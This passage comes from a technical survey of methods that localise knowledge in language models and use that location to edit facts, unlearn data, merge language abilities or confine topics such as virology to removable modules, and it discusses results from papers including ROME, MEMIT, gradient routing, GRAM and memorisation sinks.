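Across 1,000 facts, the noise lowered GPT-2 XL's probability of giving the right answer by an average of 18.6 points. Restoring a single hidden state in layer 15, at the last token of the subject's name, recovered 8.7 points. At that token, restoring feed-forward outputs recovered up to 6.6 points, compared with 1.6 for attention outputs. Meng and colleagues concluded that the middle feed-forward layers retrieve stored information about a subject at the end of its name, and that attention later copies the result to the end of the prompt. They also conjectured that any of the middle layers could store any fact.

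### Writing a new fact into a layer

To test this account, they built an editing method, Rank-One Model Editing (ROME), which rewrites a fact in one feed-forward layer. The layer's output is Wa, where a lists the activations of its neurons and the columns of the matrix W are their output vectors. ROME first records the average activations k that the subject's name produces. It then searches for an output v that would make the model say "Paris" instead of "Seattle". Finally it changes the matrix:

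W_new = W + (v − Wk)uᵀ / (uᵀk), where u = C⁻¹k

The matrix C, estimated from Wikipedia text, describes which activations tend to occur together, and it helps keep the edit from disturbing other facts. Multiplying W_new by k gives Wk + (v − Wk) = v, so the layer produces the new output for the Space Needle. The output stays the same for any activations q with uᵀq = 0. The edit generally changes the output vectors of many neurons, so it requires choosing a layer but not individual neurons.

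Meng and colleagues tested ROME on false statements from CounterFact, a dataset they created. After an edit, GPT-2 XL gave the new answer a higher probability than the true one in 100 percent of cases, and in 96.4 percent when they reworded the prompt. For similar subjects whose facts should not have changed, the true answer was more probable in 75.4 percent of cases, compared with 78.1 percent before editing. Ordinary fine-tuning of one layer also made the new answer more probable, but lowered the figure for similar subjects to 40.4 percent. On average, edits worked best in the middle layers and at the last token of the subject, which roughly matches the tracing results.

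MEMIT, a successor to ROME, edits thousands of facts at once. Meng, Sen Sharma and colleagues (2022), in *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer*, used tracing to choose layers 3 to 8 of GPT-J and divided each change equally among them. After 10,000 edits, MEMIT scored 98.9 percent on the new answers, 88.6 percent on rewordings and 73.7 percent on similar subjects. ROME, applied to one fact after another, scored about 50 percent on all three, which is no better than chance because each score compares two answers.

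*Model Editing at Scale leads to Gradual and Catastrophic Forgetting* (2024) reports that successive MEMIT edits increasingly disturb other facts and erase some earlier edits, although MEMIT loses only about a third as many earlier edits as ROME does.

### Does tracing identify the best layer to edit?

ROME's success seemed to confirm that tracing finds where facts are stored, though the comparison between tracing and editing used averages over many facts. In *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) asked whether an edit works better at the layers where tracing locates the particular fact being edited.

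They traced 652 facts that GPT-J knew and edited each one at nine different layers. Many facts had their strongest traces outside the layers that ROME and MEMIT normally edit. For each fact and layer, they compared the tracing effect with a measure of success:

rewrite score = (new probability − old probability) / (1 − old probability)

Both probabilities are for the false answer that the edit is meant to produce. An edit that raises this probability from 0.2 to 0.9 would score 0.7 / 0.8, or 0.875.

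At layer 6, the layer usually edited with ROME in this model, stronger tracing effects went with slightly less successful edits (a correlation of −0.13). In most other layers the correlation was near zero. Across all layers, the choice of layer explained 94.7 percent of the variation in edit success. Adding the tracing effect raised this to 94.8 percent.

ROME's average rewrite score exceeded 96 percent at every layer tested except the last, so there was little variation for tracing to explain. Hase and colleagues got more informative results when they varied both the editing method and the goal. They tried to erase facts, strengthen them, or make the model give the right answer despite noise on the subject. In these tests, the layer alone explained 58.5 percent of the variation on average, which left much more for tracing to explain, but tracing still added at most 3.2 percentage points.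 Tracing results were most strongly related to editing success when the editing task used the same noise as tracing.

Tracing helped ROME by drawing attention to the last token of the subject's name, where editing works better on average than at other tokens. It did not provide a way to choose which layer to edit for an individual fact.

### Overwriting a fact without removing it

Hase and colleagues suggest that an edit in one layer can override information from other layers. This is possible because every layer adds to the same hidden state. Suppose layers 5 to 9 each add 1 point to the score for "Seattle", so it leads "Paris" by 5 points. An edit to layer 15 that adds 8 points to "Paris" whenever the Space Needle comes up would change the answer without changing the parameters in layers 5 to 9. An edit to layer 3 could do the same if later layers pass its contribution on. In a real model,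 those layers also transform the contribution, so the edit has to account for this. ROME does so by optimising v against the model's final answer.

*Behemoth* (2026) gives more direct evidence that a fact can be changed in many different parts of a model. It fine-tuned every possible subset of the six layers in a small model trained on synthetic data. Training any two or more layers was enough to change a fact, even when only their attention or only their feed-forward parts could change. The choice of which parameters to train did affect how much other knowledge the model kept.

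Later work on larger models has found mixed results for tracing. *KnowledgeDebugger* (2026) reports that tracing placed the Eiffel Tower's location in layer 12, 16 or 20, depending on the wording of the prompt. In *Golden Layers and Where to Find Them* (2026), layers chosen by causal mediation analysis, the approach behind tracing, gave an overall editing score of 0.694 in GPT-2 XL, compared with 0.635 for random layers and 0.711 for layers chosen from gradients. Layers chosen from an average trace can therefore be better than random ones, even if tracing a single fact adds nothing.

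The value of tracing also depends on the model. *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) examined two models that fill in masked tokens instead of writing from left to right. Across layers, the correlation between tracing results and editing success was 0.98 in one model but only 0.33 in the other. In Llama 3.1 and 3.2, tracing pointed to early layers, but *ZeroUnlearn* (2026) reports that editing them seriously harmed the models' general abilities. Its method targets middle layers instead.

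Some newer methods choose a different location for each input. For a version of Gemma 3 that also processes images, *Towards Localized and Disentangled Knowledge Editing for Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026) reports that 96.0 percent of edits succeeded with this approach, compared with 95.2 percent when editing traced layers and 94.8 percent when editing the last three layers. On reworded prompts, it did slightly worse than both alternatives. *Addressing the Reasoning Gap* (2026) proposes editing along the circuit that the model uses for a given piece of reasoning. In *The Anatomy of an Edit*, Cao, Wang and Schütze (2026) reversed the usual order by first comparing successful and failed edits to see which computations had changed. They then used the result to decide where to adjust activations, without changing any weights.

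### Removing a fact is a stricter test

If an edit suppresses a fact without deleting it, the old answer may return when someone rephrases the question or trains the model a little further. Hase and colleagues measured erasure by the model's output, so their test could not distinguish a deleted fact from a suppressed one.

In *Mechanistic Unlearning*, Guo, Syed and colleagues (2024) argue in reply that tracing tends to select parts that turn stored knowledge into an answer, and that the earlier layers, which look the knowledge up, are a better target. To find those layers, they trained probes to read an athlete's sport from the hidden state and noted where accuracy rose sharply. They then fine-tuned only the feed-forward layers in that range so that the model would assign selected athletes a different sport. For comparison, they fine-tuned the same number of parameters chosen by tracing.

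Averaged over three models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, edits to the lookup layers worked better. When the researchers switched to multiple-choice questions, models edited in those layers gave the new answer over 40 percentage points more often than models edited elsewhere. The researchers then retrained the models on the true sports of half the edited athletes and tested them on the other half. This recovered up to 63 percent of the forgotten information after edits based on tracing, but only about 20 percent after edits to the lookup layers. In the models edited based on tracing, a probe could still read the original sport from the early layers almost perfectly.

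The advantage was smaller in another task, which changed the sport of a whole group of athletes, such as from basketball to golf for every basketball player. Most choices of location worked about equally well in that task. The retraining test was also informative only for edits to facts about individual athletes, because the other edits were either too easy or too hard to reverse, whichever parameters the researchers had changed.

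Boglioni, Rousset and colleagues (2026), in *LACUNA*, avoided the problem of locating knowledge by choosing which parameters would store it. They taught models with 1 and 7 billion parameters the email addresses, phone numbers and other details of invented people. They divided the people into six groups and let text about each group change only its own randomly scattered 5 percent of the eligible parameters. They then used three existing methods to remove the information about half the groups, and measured whether each method changed the parameters assigned to those groups more than other parameters. A score of 0.5 means the method showed no preference for the assigned parameters, and 1 means it separated them perfectly from the others.

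For email addresses in the smaller model, the best existing method scored 0.515, while a simple method that was given the storage sites scored 0.915. The existing method still suppressed the addresses almost as well. But when the researchers fine-tuned the models on other people's details and asked about each removed address up to 200 times, the method that was given the sites leaked the fewest addresses. For phone and driver's licence numbers, the best existing method resisted this attack equally well.

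This shows that locating knowledge accurately can make its removal more durable, but location was unusually useful in this experiment because information about the people to forget and the people to remember was in separate parameters, which may not be true of a normal model. Boglioni and colleagues also cite a 2025 study by Lee and colleagues, which found that success at removing knowledge did not depend on targeting the parameters that localisation methods select.

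Removing a tendency can require changes in several places. *Model Unlearning Objectives Vary for Distinct Language Functions* (2026) reports that, for toxic language in Llama 3.1 8B, changing one or two layers had little effect, while changing three or more usually helped. The choice of layers mattered nearly as much as the number. These results came from trying different combinations, so they show that good locations exist, but not that a localisation method can find them.

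### Reading a parameter's effect on the output

Cui, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *DV-Lens*, locate facts by estimating which words each column of a weight matrix makes more or less probable. Reading a column directly as words, as the logit lens does with hidden states, ignores the layers that follow. DV-Lens includes their average effect:

change in word scores = U J w

Here w is the column, J estimates how a small change at that point alters the final hidden state, and U converts the final state into a score for every word. In 720 tests on nine models, this calculation correctly predicted 98 percent of the time whether a word's score would rise or fall. It was less accurate at predicting which words' scores would change most.

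In 21 models, they then edited the columns most closely linked to a fact. To remove an answer, they subtracted the part of each column that promotes it. To steer towards another answer, they added a part that promotes the new one. To swap answers, they did both. The table gives the best results among the eight edit sizes they tried, counting only cases that the original model had answered correctly.

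| Change | Successes | Rate | Share of columns edited |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remove an answer | 61 of 66 | 92% | 5% |
| Steer towards an answer | 28 of 66 | 42% | 0.1–0.2% |
| Swap one answer for another | 23 of 66 | 35% | 5% |

Removal is the easiest of these tests to pass, because damage that only stops the model from giving its original answer can count as a success, while the other two tests require a particular new answer. Editing 5 percent of the columns is also a large change to make for one fact. These rates therefore don't show that the fact could be separated from the rest of the model, or that it would stay removed after further training.

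### Improving a language through its neurons

Language-specific neurons offer another way to test whether knowing an ability's location helps to change it. *Language-specific Neurons Do Not Facilitate Cross-Lingual Transfer* (Mondal, Sen and colleagues, 2025) reports attempts to improve Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral Nemo 12B with them. The researchers trained the models on tasks in English and tested them in other languages, while setting the neurons for the test language to a fixed value. They chose the neurons with either LAPE or a second method based on high activations.

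The first task was to judge whether one sentence follows from another, in Vietnamese, Hindi and Urdu. No intervention raised accuracy by more than 0.6 points, and one lowered it by 40 points. The second task was to answer questions about a passage in Vietnamese, Hindi or Chinese. The table gives the percentage of answers that exactly matched the reference answer, averaged over the three languages.

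| Model and selection method | No change | Average | 90th percentile | Zero | 10th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1, LAPE | 45.0 | 30.0 | 23.3 | 29.3 | 26.7 |
| Llama 3.1, high activations | 45.0 | 44.7 | 38.3 | 45.0 | 39.0 |
| Mistral Nemo, LAPE | 41.3 | 33.7 | 25.7 | 16.3 | 23.7 |
| Mistral Nemo, high activations | 41.3 | 27.7 | 28.7 | 40.0 | 0.0 |

A few individual scores rose. For example, fixing the second set of neurons at their average values raised Llama 3.1's Chinese score from 56 to 61 percent. Doing the same with LAPE's neurons cut it to 10 percent. Mondal and colleagues suggest that the neurons also carry information about the task, which a fixed value overwrites.

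They also argue that zero is a poor "off" value, because setting neurons to zero often did little harm, while setting them to their 10th percentile did much more. The table supports this for the second set of neurons but not for LAPE's, where zero did considerable damage. The 10th percentile isn't clearly a better "off" value, because a very low value could do harm simply by being abnormal for most tokens. Still, for the English neurons with negative activations, zero also did far less damage than a different value.

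Fine-tuning did not help either. Mondal and colleagues trained the neurons for English, for the test language or for both, along with the attention layers. On the sentence task, Llama 3.1 scored 80.1 or 80.2 percent in Vietnamese, compared with 80.5 percent without this training. Training random neurons gave similar results.

Zhao and colleagues, by contrast, had improved a model by training a language's neurons, while training random ones brought no gain. But they trained on text in that language, which could teach the model something new about it, whereas Mondal and colleagues trained on English examples of a task and hoped the ability would carry over. Mondal and colleagues also trained the attention layers in every comparison, so the model could learn the task there whichever neurons they chose. Zhao and colleagues trained only the selected parameters, which made the selection matter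 more. The two results are compatible because training a language's neurons can be an efficient way for a model to learn from text in that language, even if it doesn't transfer abilities from English.

### Combining abilities from different layers

Whole layers have proved more useful than individual neurons for changing an ability. *Layer Swapping for Zero-Shot Cross-Lingual Transfer in Large Language Models* (2024) introduced a method for teaching a model mathematics in a language that lacks mathematical training data. Developers fine-tune one copy of the model on mathematics in English and another on general instructions in the target language. They then replace the first and last layers of the mathematics copy with those of the language copy.

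In *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Model Merging for Cross-Lingual Transfer in LLMs*, Bandarkar and Peng (2025) compared this with other ways of combining the same training data. They tested four models with 7 or 8 billion parameters on school mathematics in Bengali, Swahili and Telugu. The language copy typically supplied the first six or eight layers and the last two or four.

| Training | Average accuracy |
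|---|---|
| None | 19.0% |
| English mathematics only | 19.6% |
| Target language only | 20.3% |
| Both, mixed together | 20.4% |
| Both in one run, each changing its own parameters | 21.0% |
| Layer swapping, training only the layers to be kept | 20.4% |
| Layer swapping, training all layers | 21.5% |

Layer swapping scored 2.5 points higher than the original models and 1.1 points higher than mixed training. These gains are small, and merging separately trained models can beat mixed training for reasons unrelated to location. A test on English mathematics isolates the effect of location better. Training only the middle layers raised accuracy from 78.4 to 79.8 percent, almost as much as training every layer (80.1 percent). Training only the outer layers lowered it slightly, to 78.2 percent.

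Swapping worked best when Bandarkar and Peng trained all the layers and then discarded the changes to some of them. When they froze those layers from the start, the changes to the other layers were slightly worse. Knowing the location was therefore more useful for deciding which changes to keep than where to train.

Merging becomes much harder when two models use the same layers for different purposes. Gain, Singh and Ekbal (2026), in *One Model to Translate Them All?*, fine-tuned separate copies of Qwen2.5 3B to translate between English and each of Hindi, Bengali, Tamil and Telugu. They then merged the copies by combining the changes from fine-tuning throughout the network. The table gives BLEU scores averaged over the four languages.

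| Model | Into English | From English |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 10.8 | 2.3 |
| Separate model for each language | 32.6 | 18.2 |
| One model trained on all four languages | 17.9 | 11.2 |
| Best merged model | 22.1 | 3.6 |

When every copy translated into English, merging kept about two-thirds of the specialised copies' performance and did better than training one model on all four languages. When the copies translated into different languages, merging lost almost everything they had learned. Gain and colleagues found that the copies used largely the same neurons but had changed the upper layers in incompatible ways. Restoring the upper layers trained for the target language improved the translations. This fits the evidence that late layers determine the output language, and it explains why layer swapping, which takes each layer from only one copy, avoids the conflict.

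### Which changes benefit

Knowing where an ability sits has helped most with removing facts durably and with combining abilities. To remove a fact for good, a developer has to change the parameters that supply it, or further training may bring it back. To combine two abilities, knowing roughly which layers each one needs can be enough. The evidence for both uses is still limited. The best results on removal come from a few kinds of facts and from storage sites that researchers chose in advance.

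Knowing the location has helped much less with inserting a new answer, because edits to many different layers can override the old one. Changing language-specific neurons has also not reliably transferred an ability from English to another language. In these cases, a neuron or layer can be necessary for the model's current behavior without being the best place to change that behavior.

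## Can training confine an ability to chosen parameters?

The methods described so far search a trained model for the parameters behind an ability. A developer can also choose the parameters before training begins and control which data may change them. Boglioni and colleagues did this to create facts whose location they knew. Developers can use the same idea to remove knowledge. For example, if a model learned all its virology in one known set of neurons, deleting them would remove that knowledge.

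### Routing updates to chosen parameters

In ordinary training, every example can change every parameter. Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues (2024), in *Gradient Routing*, restrict this with a mask that depends on the example. In its simplest form:

change in a parameter = −(learning rate × mask × gradient)

The example updates parameters with a mask of 1 as usual and leaves those with a mask of 0 unchanged, although the model still uses all of them to make its prediction.

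To make an ability removable, Cloud and colleagues add new neurons to some layers (expand), direct the updates from the forget data to those neurons during training (route), and delete the neurons afterwards (ablate). They then train the model briefly on retain data to repair the damage from the deletion.

They tested this on a model with 28 million parameters trained on children's stories. The forget data were the 20 percent of stories that mentioned forests, trees or woodland. They compared it with data filtering, which means training a new model without the forget data, and with representation misdirection for unlearning (RMU), which fine-tunes a finished model to corrupt its hidden states on forget data. When every forget story had a label, filtering was the most robust method. Retraining on just 64 forget stories undid most of RMU's effect. When some forget stories lacked labels, gradient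 routing removed more than filtering did, even after retraining. But it also made the model worse on the other stories, and the damage grew as the researchers routed more data.

Deleting the chosen neurons can immediately do a lot of harm beyond the targeted ability. In a model with 700 million parameters, Cloud and colleagues routed 20 tokens related to virology, such as "virus" and "vaccine", to 80 neurons in each of the first eight layers. Deleting those neurons raised the loss by about 1.7 nats on texts about hazardous biology and 1.9 nats on ordinary web text, so most of the immediate damage was not specific to virology. The loss was higher on biology than on web text, relative to the original levels, only after the researchers fine-tuned the damaged model on web text and then on two of the biology texts. It was then 0.18 nats above its original level on biology and 0.03 nats above on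 web text.

### Absorption

Missing labels weaken filtering because the model trains on each unlabelled forget example as it would on any other text. Cloud and colleagues suggest that gradient routing is less affected because of absorption, in which labelled examples first build up features for a topic in the chosen neurons. Those neurons also become active on unlabelled examples of the topic and help to predict them. This leaves little error for the other parameters to correct, so they learn little about the topic.

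Suppose the model assigns the correct next word in an unlabelled Spanish sentence a probability of 0.9 when the Spanish neurons are active and 0.2 when they are not. The training signal for that word's score is 1 minus its probability, which is 0.1 in the first case and 0.8 in the second. With the Spanish neurons active, the signal that reaches the rest of the model is one-eighth as strong.

This can work only if the chosen neurons take part in predicting the unlabelled examples. Cloud and colleagues also tried a design with two separate experts, one for the labelled forget stories and one for everything else, including unlabelled forget stories. Deleting the first expert removed the topic only when every forget story had a label.

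Absorption may also extend to related topics. In another model, Cloud and colleagues confined the updates for the word "California" to a single coordinate of the hidden state in the middle layers. After training, the words most closely aligned with that coordinate included Oregon, Texas and Sacramento, although the researchers had not confined the updates for any of those words. But related words tend to have similar vectors in any language model, so absorption may not be the only reason.

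### Selective gradient masking

Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Data Filtering*, developed a stricter version called selective gradient masking. Before training, they set aside some attention heads and neurons in every layer as forget parameters. The rest of the model consists of retain parameters. They treat each training text according to its label:

| Type of data | Parameters used for the prediction | Parameters updated |
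|---|---|---|
| Labelled forget data | All | Forget parameters only |
| Unlabelled data | All | All |
| Labelled retain data | Retain parameters only | Retain parameters only |

The last row trains the model to work without its forget parameters, which the researchers set to zero after training.

Shilov and colleagues also block updates at a different point from Cloud and colleagues. They calculate all the gradients normally, then discard those for the retain parameters. Cloud and colleagues blocked the gradient at the neurons' activations, which changes the gradients that reach earlier layers but still lets forget data change the vectors that carry the neurons' output onward.

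They first tried to make Spanish removable from a 64-million-parameter model trained on 1.2 billion tokens of children's stories in English and machine-translated Spanish. In each layer, they set aside 1 of the 32 attention heads and 64 of the 2,048 neurons for Spanish. With perfect labels, all the Spanish stories counted as forget data, a quarter of the English stories as retain data, and the rest as unlabelled. They then moved increasing amounts of the Spanish into the unlabelled group.

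They measured how much Spanish still reached the rest of the model by comparing it with ordinary models trained on all the English and varying amounts of Spanish:

leakage = Spanish tokens an ordinary model needs to reach the same loss on Spanish / unlabelled Spanish tokens

With 20 percent of the Spanish unlabelled, the model saw 144 million Spanish tokens without masking. After removal, it predicted Spanish about as well as an ordinary model trained on 965,000 Spanish tokens. Leakage, the second count divided by the first, was therefore 0.7 percent. It stayed between 0.5 and 2 percent with up to 40 percent of the Spanish unlabelled. Under filtering, leakage is always 100 percent, because the model learns normally from every Spanish story that the filter misses.

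These figures may be too low. Deleting parameters can make a model assign extremely low probabilities to some words, which raises the loss even if the model still knows some Spanish. Shilov and colleagues corrected for this in their other comparisons by adjusting each word's score after training, but not when measuring leakage.

Leakage fell as the models grew from 8 to 64 million parameters. This is encouraging, but even the largest is tiny by current standards. Spanish is also an easy case because it shares few words with English. Finally, the researchers removed labels at random, whereas a real classifier is more likely to miss particular kinds of text, such as a biology lesson inside a novel.

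The corrected results still favour selective gradient masking when labels are imperfect. With 1 percent of the Spanish text unlabelled, it removed Spanish almost as thoroughly as a perfect filter, but left the model's English slightly worse, at about the level a filtered model reaches after 80 percent of its training. If every forget example is labelled, filtering removes the ability just as well and harms other abilities less.

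To look for absorption, Shilov and colleagues measured how much new stories would change each group of parameters without masks. The forget parameters received much larger updates from Spanish than from English, which supports absorption. The retain parameters received updates of similar size from both languages, only slightly larger from English. This is harder to explain, given how little Spanish the retain parameters learned. Shilov and colleagues suggest that the direction of the updates matters as well as their size.

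### Removing biology from a model trained on Wikipedia

Biology shares much more of its vocabulary with other subjects than Spanish does with English. Shilov and colleagues trained a model with 254 million parameters on English Wikipedia and used an existing classifier to label the articles by subject. Biology made up 3.7 percent of the text. They compared selective gradient masking with a weak filter, which removed only the biology articles, and a strict filter, which also removed articles on medicine, chemistry, and earth and environment.

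They expressed each model's losses as a compute penalty, meaning how much less computation an ordinary model would need to perform equally well. A model with a 5 percent penalty is as good as an ordinary one trained with 95 percent of the computation, and a model with a negative penalty is better than the ordinary one.

| Method | Biology | Related subjects | General knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|
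| Weak filter | 95% | 7% | −10% |
| Strict filter | 96% | 67% | −15% |
| Selective gradient masking | 99% | 38% | 5% |

Elsewhere the paper reports the loss of general knowledge as 6 percent. The filtered models improved on general knowledge because they used the same computation on fewer subjects. Selective gradient masking removed the most biology and preserved more of the related subjects than the strict filter. But all three methods removed at least 95 percent of the biology by this measure, and the weak filter did so with much less damage to related subjects. Masking therefore has only a modest advantage over filtering in this experiment. The advantage would matter more if a capable model could learn something dangerous from the few texts that a filter misses.

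The removal was also hard to reverse. Shilov and colleagues fine-tuned each model on equal parts biology and other text until it predicted biology as well as an ordinary model. This took 13 million biology tokens for RMU, 85 million for the weak filter, and 92 million for both the strict filter and selective gradient masking. The 92 million tokens are about two-thirds as much biology as the original training text contained.

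A model that is worse at everything may also take longer to relearn biology. To check this, the researchers repeated the test with filtered models whose training they had stopped early, when their general knowledge matched that of the model trained with selective gradient masking. That model then took about as long to relearn biology as the weakly filtered one. Its loss on biology fell faster at first, which suggests that the deletion had suppressed some of the knowledge rather than removed it.

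The masked model never learned much of the biology that the deletion was meant to remove. Its compute penalty on biology was already 85 percent before the deletion, so a biologist would have gained little from using it. When Shilov and colleagues set aside more neurons and let training on biology change the word vectors and some other shared parameters, the penalty before deletion fell to 30 percent. After deletion it was 88 percent, compared with 95 percent for filtering.

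### Modules for several topics

A developer might want to give a vetted laboratory a model that is good at virology, and everyone else the same model without it. Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, designed gradient-routed auxiliary modules (GRAM) for this purpose. Each feed-forward layer has a large core and one small module of extra neurons per sensitive topic:

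layer output = core(h) + m₁A₁(h) + m₂A₂(h) + …

Here h is the incoming vector, Aᵢ is the module for topic i, and mᵢ is 1 if the module is on and 0 if it is off.

On virology text, the core and the virology module make the prediction together. Training on this text always updates the module, but it updates the rest of the model only part of the time (half the time in the main experiment). On general text, the core usually makes the prediction alone, but sometimes a randomly chosen module is used and updated too. This prepares the core to work with or without the modules.

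Roland and colleagues measure performance against an ordinary model of the same size trained on all the data:

compute ratio = training steps the ordinary model needed to reach the same loss / its total training steps

If the ordinary model trains for 10,000 steps and reaches GRAM's loss on virology after 6,000, GRAM's compute ratio on virology is 0.6. Developers want a ratio near 1 on topics they mean to keep and a low ratio on topics they mean to remove.

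Their first test used a 26-million-parameter model and children's stories on 48 topics, four of which had their own modules. The table gives average compute ratios over five versions of the model, one with every module off and four with a single module on. MaxEnt is an unlearning method that fine-tunes a finished model to make its predictions on the forget data as uncertain as possible. LoRA is a common fine-tuning method that freezes a model and adds small trainable matrices, called adapters, to its weights. Roland and colleagues trained a model on the general stories and then added one adapter per topic.

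| Method | General stories | Topics kept | Topics removed | Topics removed, after fine-tuning on them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRAM | 0.94 | 0.95 | 0.77 | 0.86 |
| Data filtering | 0.96 | 0.96 | 0.78 | 0.87 |
| LoRA | 0.84 | 0.93 | 0.69 | 0.77 |
| MaxEnt | 0.96 | 0.93 | 0.84 | 0.98 |

GRAM closely matched filtering, which needed five separate training runs. The ratios for removed topics were high even under filtering, because stories about aliens share most of their language with other stories. After brief fine-tuning on the removed topics, performance under MaxEnt recovered almost completely.

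The main test used models with 800 million parameters and more realistic data. The general data were 16 billion tokens of web text, code and scientific papers. The topics with modules were virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and the programming language Lisp, with about 40 million tokens each. GRAM again matched filtering on general text, the topics kept and the topics removed, and so did LoRA. Roland and colleagues note that their setting favoured LoRA, because an adapter has limited capacity and each topic had little text.

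In smaller models, the researchers also trained LoRA adapters with GRAM's procedure, and GRAM's extra neurons with the LoRA procedure. The results depended mainly on the training procedure and little on the form of the added parameters.

GRAM's four modules can each be on or off, so one training run gives 16 configurations, while filtering would need 16 separate runs. The main results cover six of these configurations: no modules, each module alone, and all four together. GRAM performed as well on virology with all four modules on as with the virology module alone, although training had never combined all four. Adding all four LoRA adapters at once made performance worse on every topic.

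In the other test, the researchers hid half the labels at random. Filtering and LoRA treated the unlabelled text as general text, while GRAM used and updated all its modules on it. With every module off, GRAM's compute ratio on the removed topics was 0.60, compared with 0.85 for both filtering and LoRA. Its ratio on general text was 0.96, slightly below filtering's 0.99. Roland and colleagues attribute the difference to absorption but did not test that explanation directly. They had to shrink the modules to make GRAM work well in this setting.

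### Does removal hold up in larger models?

Roland and colleagues trained models at seven sizes from 50 million to 5 billion parameters, using more data for the larger ones. At each size they kept virology and removed the other topics. The results for GRAM and LoRA both stayed close to those for filtering, and the compute ratio on the removed topics fell as the models grew. The 5-billion-parameter GRAM model did unexpectedly well on virology, probably because the researchers had changed how they combined updates from different batches without readjusting the amount of topic text. They trained only one model per method at the two largest sizes, so the trend is less certain there.

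The compute ratio can fall even as larger models get better at the removed topics. This can happen if the model without the module improves more slowly with size than the ordinary model. In a post about the work, Roland and colleagues confirm that the larger models were still better at the removed topics in absolute terms. A developer who wants to keep a dangerous ability below a fixed level therefore cannot rely on the ratio alone.

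Removal also became harder to reverse in larger models, but part of this trend comes from the test. The researchers fine-tuned every model on about half a million tokens per removed topic, which is a much smaller share of a large model's training data than of a small model's. They expect that an attacker with much more data could recover part of the ability, as with filtered models.

Nobody has yet shown how to turn a GRAM model into an assistant. Instruction tuning changes parameters throughout a model and could spread an ability beyond its module. Roland and colleagues leave this question open. Anthropic, which collaborated on the research, has not used the method in its production models.

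### When strict separation does harm

Results from a year earlier were much less favourable. In *Memorization Sinks*, Ghosal, Maini and Raghunathan (2025) wanted to delete stories that a model had learned word for word. They repeated 100 children's stories 128 times each in the training data, alongside 20,000 stories that appeared once. In each feed-forward layer, the repeated stories could change only one group of neurons, and the other stories could change only the remaining neurons.

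The resulting model was clearly worse at predicting new stories than an ordinary one, even with all its neurons in place. The repeated stories also contained useful information about language that most of the model could not learn from them. Deleting the neurons set aside for the repeated stories made the model even worse, and this damage grew as training went on.

Ghosal and colleagues attribute the second problem to co-adaptation. Suppose a word needs a score of 10, and the neurons for repeated stories happen to contribute 3 whenever they are active. The other neurons then learn to contribute only 7. Deleting the neurons for repeated stories leaves a score of 7, although the others would have learned to contribute 10 if they had trained alone. Updating the two groups separately does not prevent this, because each group still learns with the other's output present.

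Their remedy is to share more neurons across stories and keep the removable ones inactive most of the time. In each feed-forward layer, 70 percent of the neurons learn from every story. The rest form a pool of removable neurons called memorisation sinks. Each story's identification number determines which 30 percent of the pool it activates, so a repeated story always activates the same sinks.

The researchers did not specify which information should be stored in which neurons. General patterns occur in many stories, so training keeps reinforcing them in the shared neurons. The exact wording of one story is not reinforced in this way, and updates from other stories tend to erase it from the shared neurons. Each sink is active on fewer stories, so it retains the wording better. Once the sinks can predict the wording, little error remains for the shared neurons to learn from, much as in absorption.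 Because different stories use different sinks, the shared neurons also cannot come to depend on any particular set of them.

After the researchers deleted all the sinks, the model predicted new stories about as well as an ordinary model. Its loss on the repeated stories rose from near zero to about two-thirds of the loss of a model that had not memorised them, so the deletion removed much of the memorisation but not all of it. In models with 360 million and 1.7 billion parameters, deleting the sinks closed at least half the gap between the loss on repeated stories and the loss on new ones. The method still worked when up to 10 percent of the repetitions had wrong identification numbers, but it worked much less well at 50 percent.

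Two differences probably explain why strict masking failed here but worked better for Shilov and colleagues, though no experiment has compared them directly. First, a model can learn English without Spanish, but the repeated and unrepeated stories were of the same kind, so each group of neurons missed training that it needed. Second, Shilov and colleagues switched the forget parameters off for labelled retain data, which trained the rest of the model to work without them. The strict masking experiment did not include such training.

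GRAM's results depend on how often the core learns from text on the modules' topics and how often it trains alone. In Roland and colleagues' tests on the children's stories, when the core never learned from text on those topics, the compute ratio was 0.90 on general stories, 0.88 on kept topics and 0.69 on removed topics. When it always did, the ratios rose to 0.97, 1.04 and 0.89. This sharing improved the model but left much more of the removed topics in the core. When a random module was active on every general story, so that the core never trained alone, switching off all the modules lowered the ratio on general stories to 0.79. With a moderate amount of training alone, that ratio was about 0.93.

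Sharing more parameters across all data does not always improve removal. Shilov and colleagues tested a version of their method that resembles memorisation sinks because it lets all data update the attention heads and some feed-forward parameters. This version retained more general knowledge than full masking, but it removed less biology knowledge for a given level of general knowledge. It did not give each text its own set of sinks, so it was not a direct test of memorisation sinks.

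### Removing one article out of six million

A separate module for every document would be impractical if any one of millions of documents might need removing. In *Natively Unlearnable Large Language Models*, Ghosal, Maini and Raghunathan (2026) adapted memorisation sinks to this problem at about the same time as others were developing GRAM. They trained one of their models, which they call NULLs, on about 6 million Wikipedia articles. It had 1 billion parameters. Each feed-forward layer had 500 shared neurons and a pool of 8,000 sinks, and an article's title determined which 100 sinks were used for that article.

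To remove an article, the researchers replaced its set of sinks with that of the most similar article. They measured what the model still knew by the ratio of the probability of a right answer to the average probability of plausible wrong ones. This ratio mostly fell close to zero for facts found in only one article, but hardly changed for facts that also appeared elsewhere. The results closely matched those of a model trained without the removed articles. Two methods that fine-tuned a finished model damaged shared facts about as fast as they removed the targeted ones.

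A second experiment used 5,000 groups of web pages and the seven Harry Potter books as sources. With the books' sinks off, the model relearned the books from further training no faster than a model that had never seen them. An ordinary unlearning method failed within 10 training steps. NULLs averaged 56.0 percent on four general tests, compared with 55.5 percent for an ordinary model.

In these tests, removal meant running the model without certain sinks. The sinks stayed in the model, and other articles still depended on them. With 100 sinks out of 8,000 per article, each sink serves about 75,000 articles. Deleting one article's sinks would remove only about 1 percent of any other article's sinks. But deleting the sinks of 80 randomly chosen articles would remove about 63 percent of the pool and much of the information stored about every other article. Permanent deletion therefore works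 better for a few requests than for many. A developer who publishes the whole model cannot rely on leaving the sinks unused.

A removal request must also match a source that the developer defined before training. If a model is organised by article, someone who wants every mention of their name removed would need a different method. As with GRAM, the effect of later training is unknown.

### Removing unwanted behaviour after reinforcement learning

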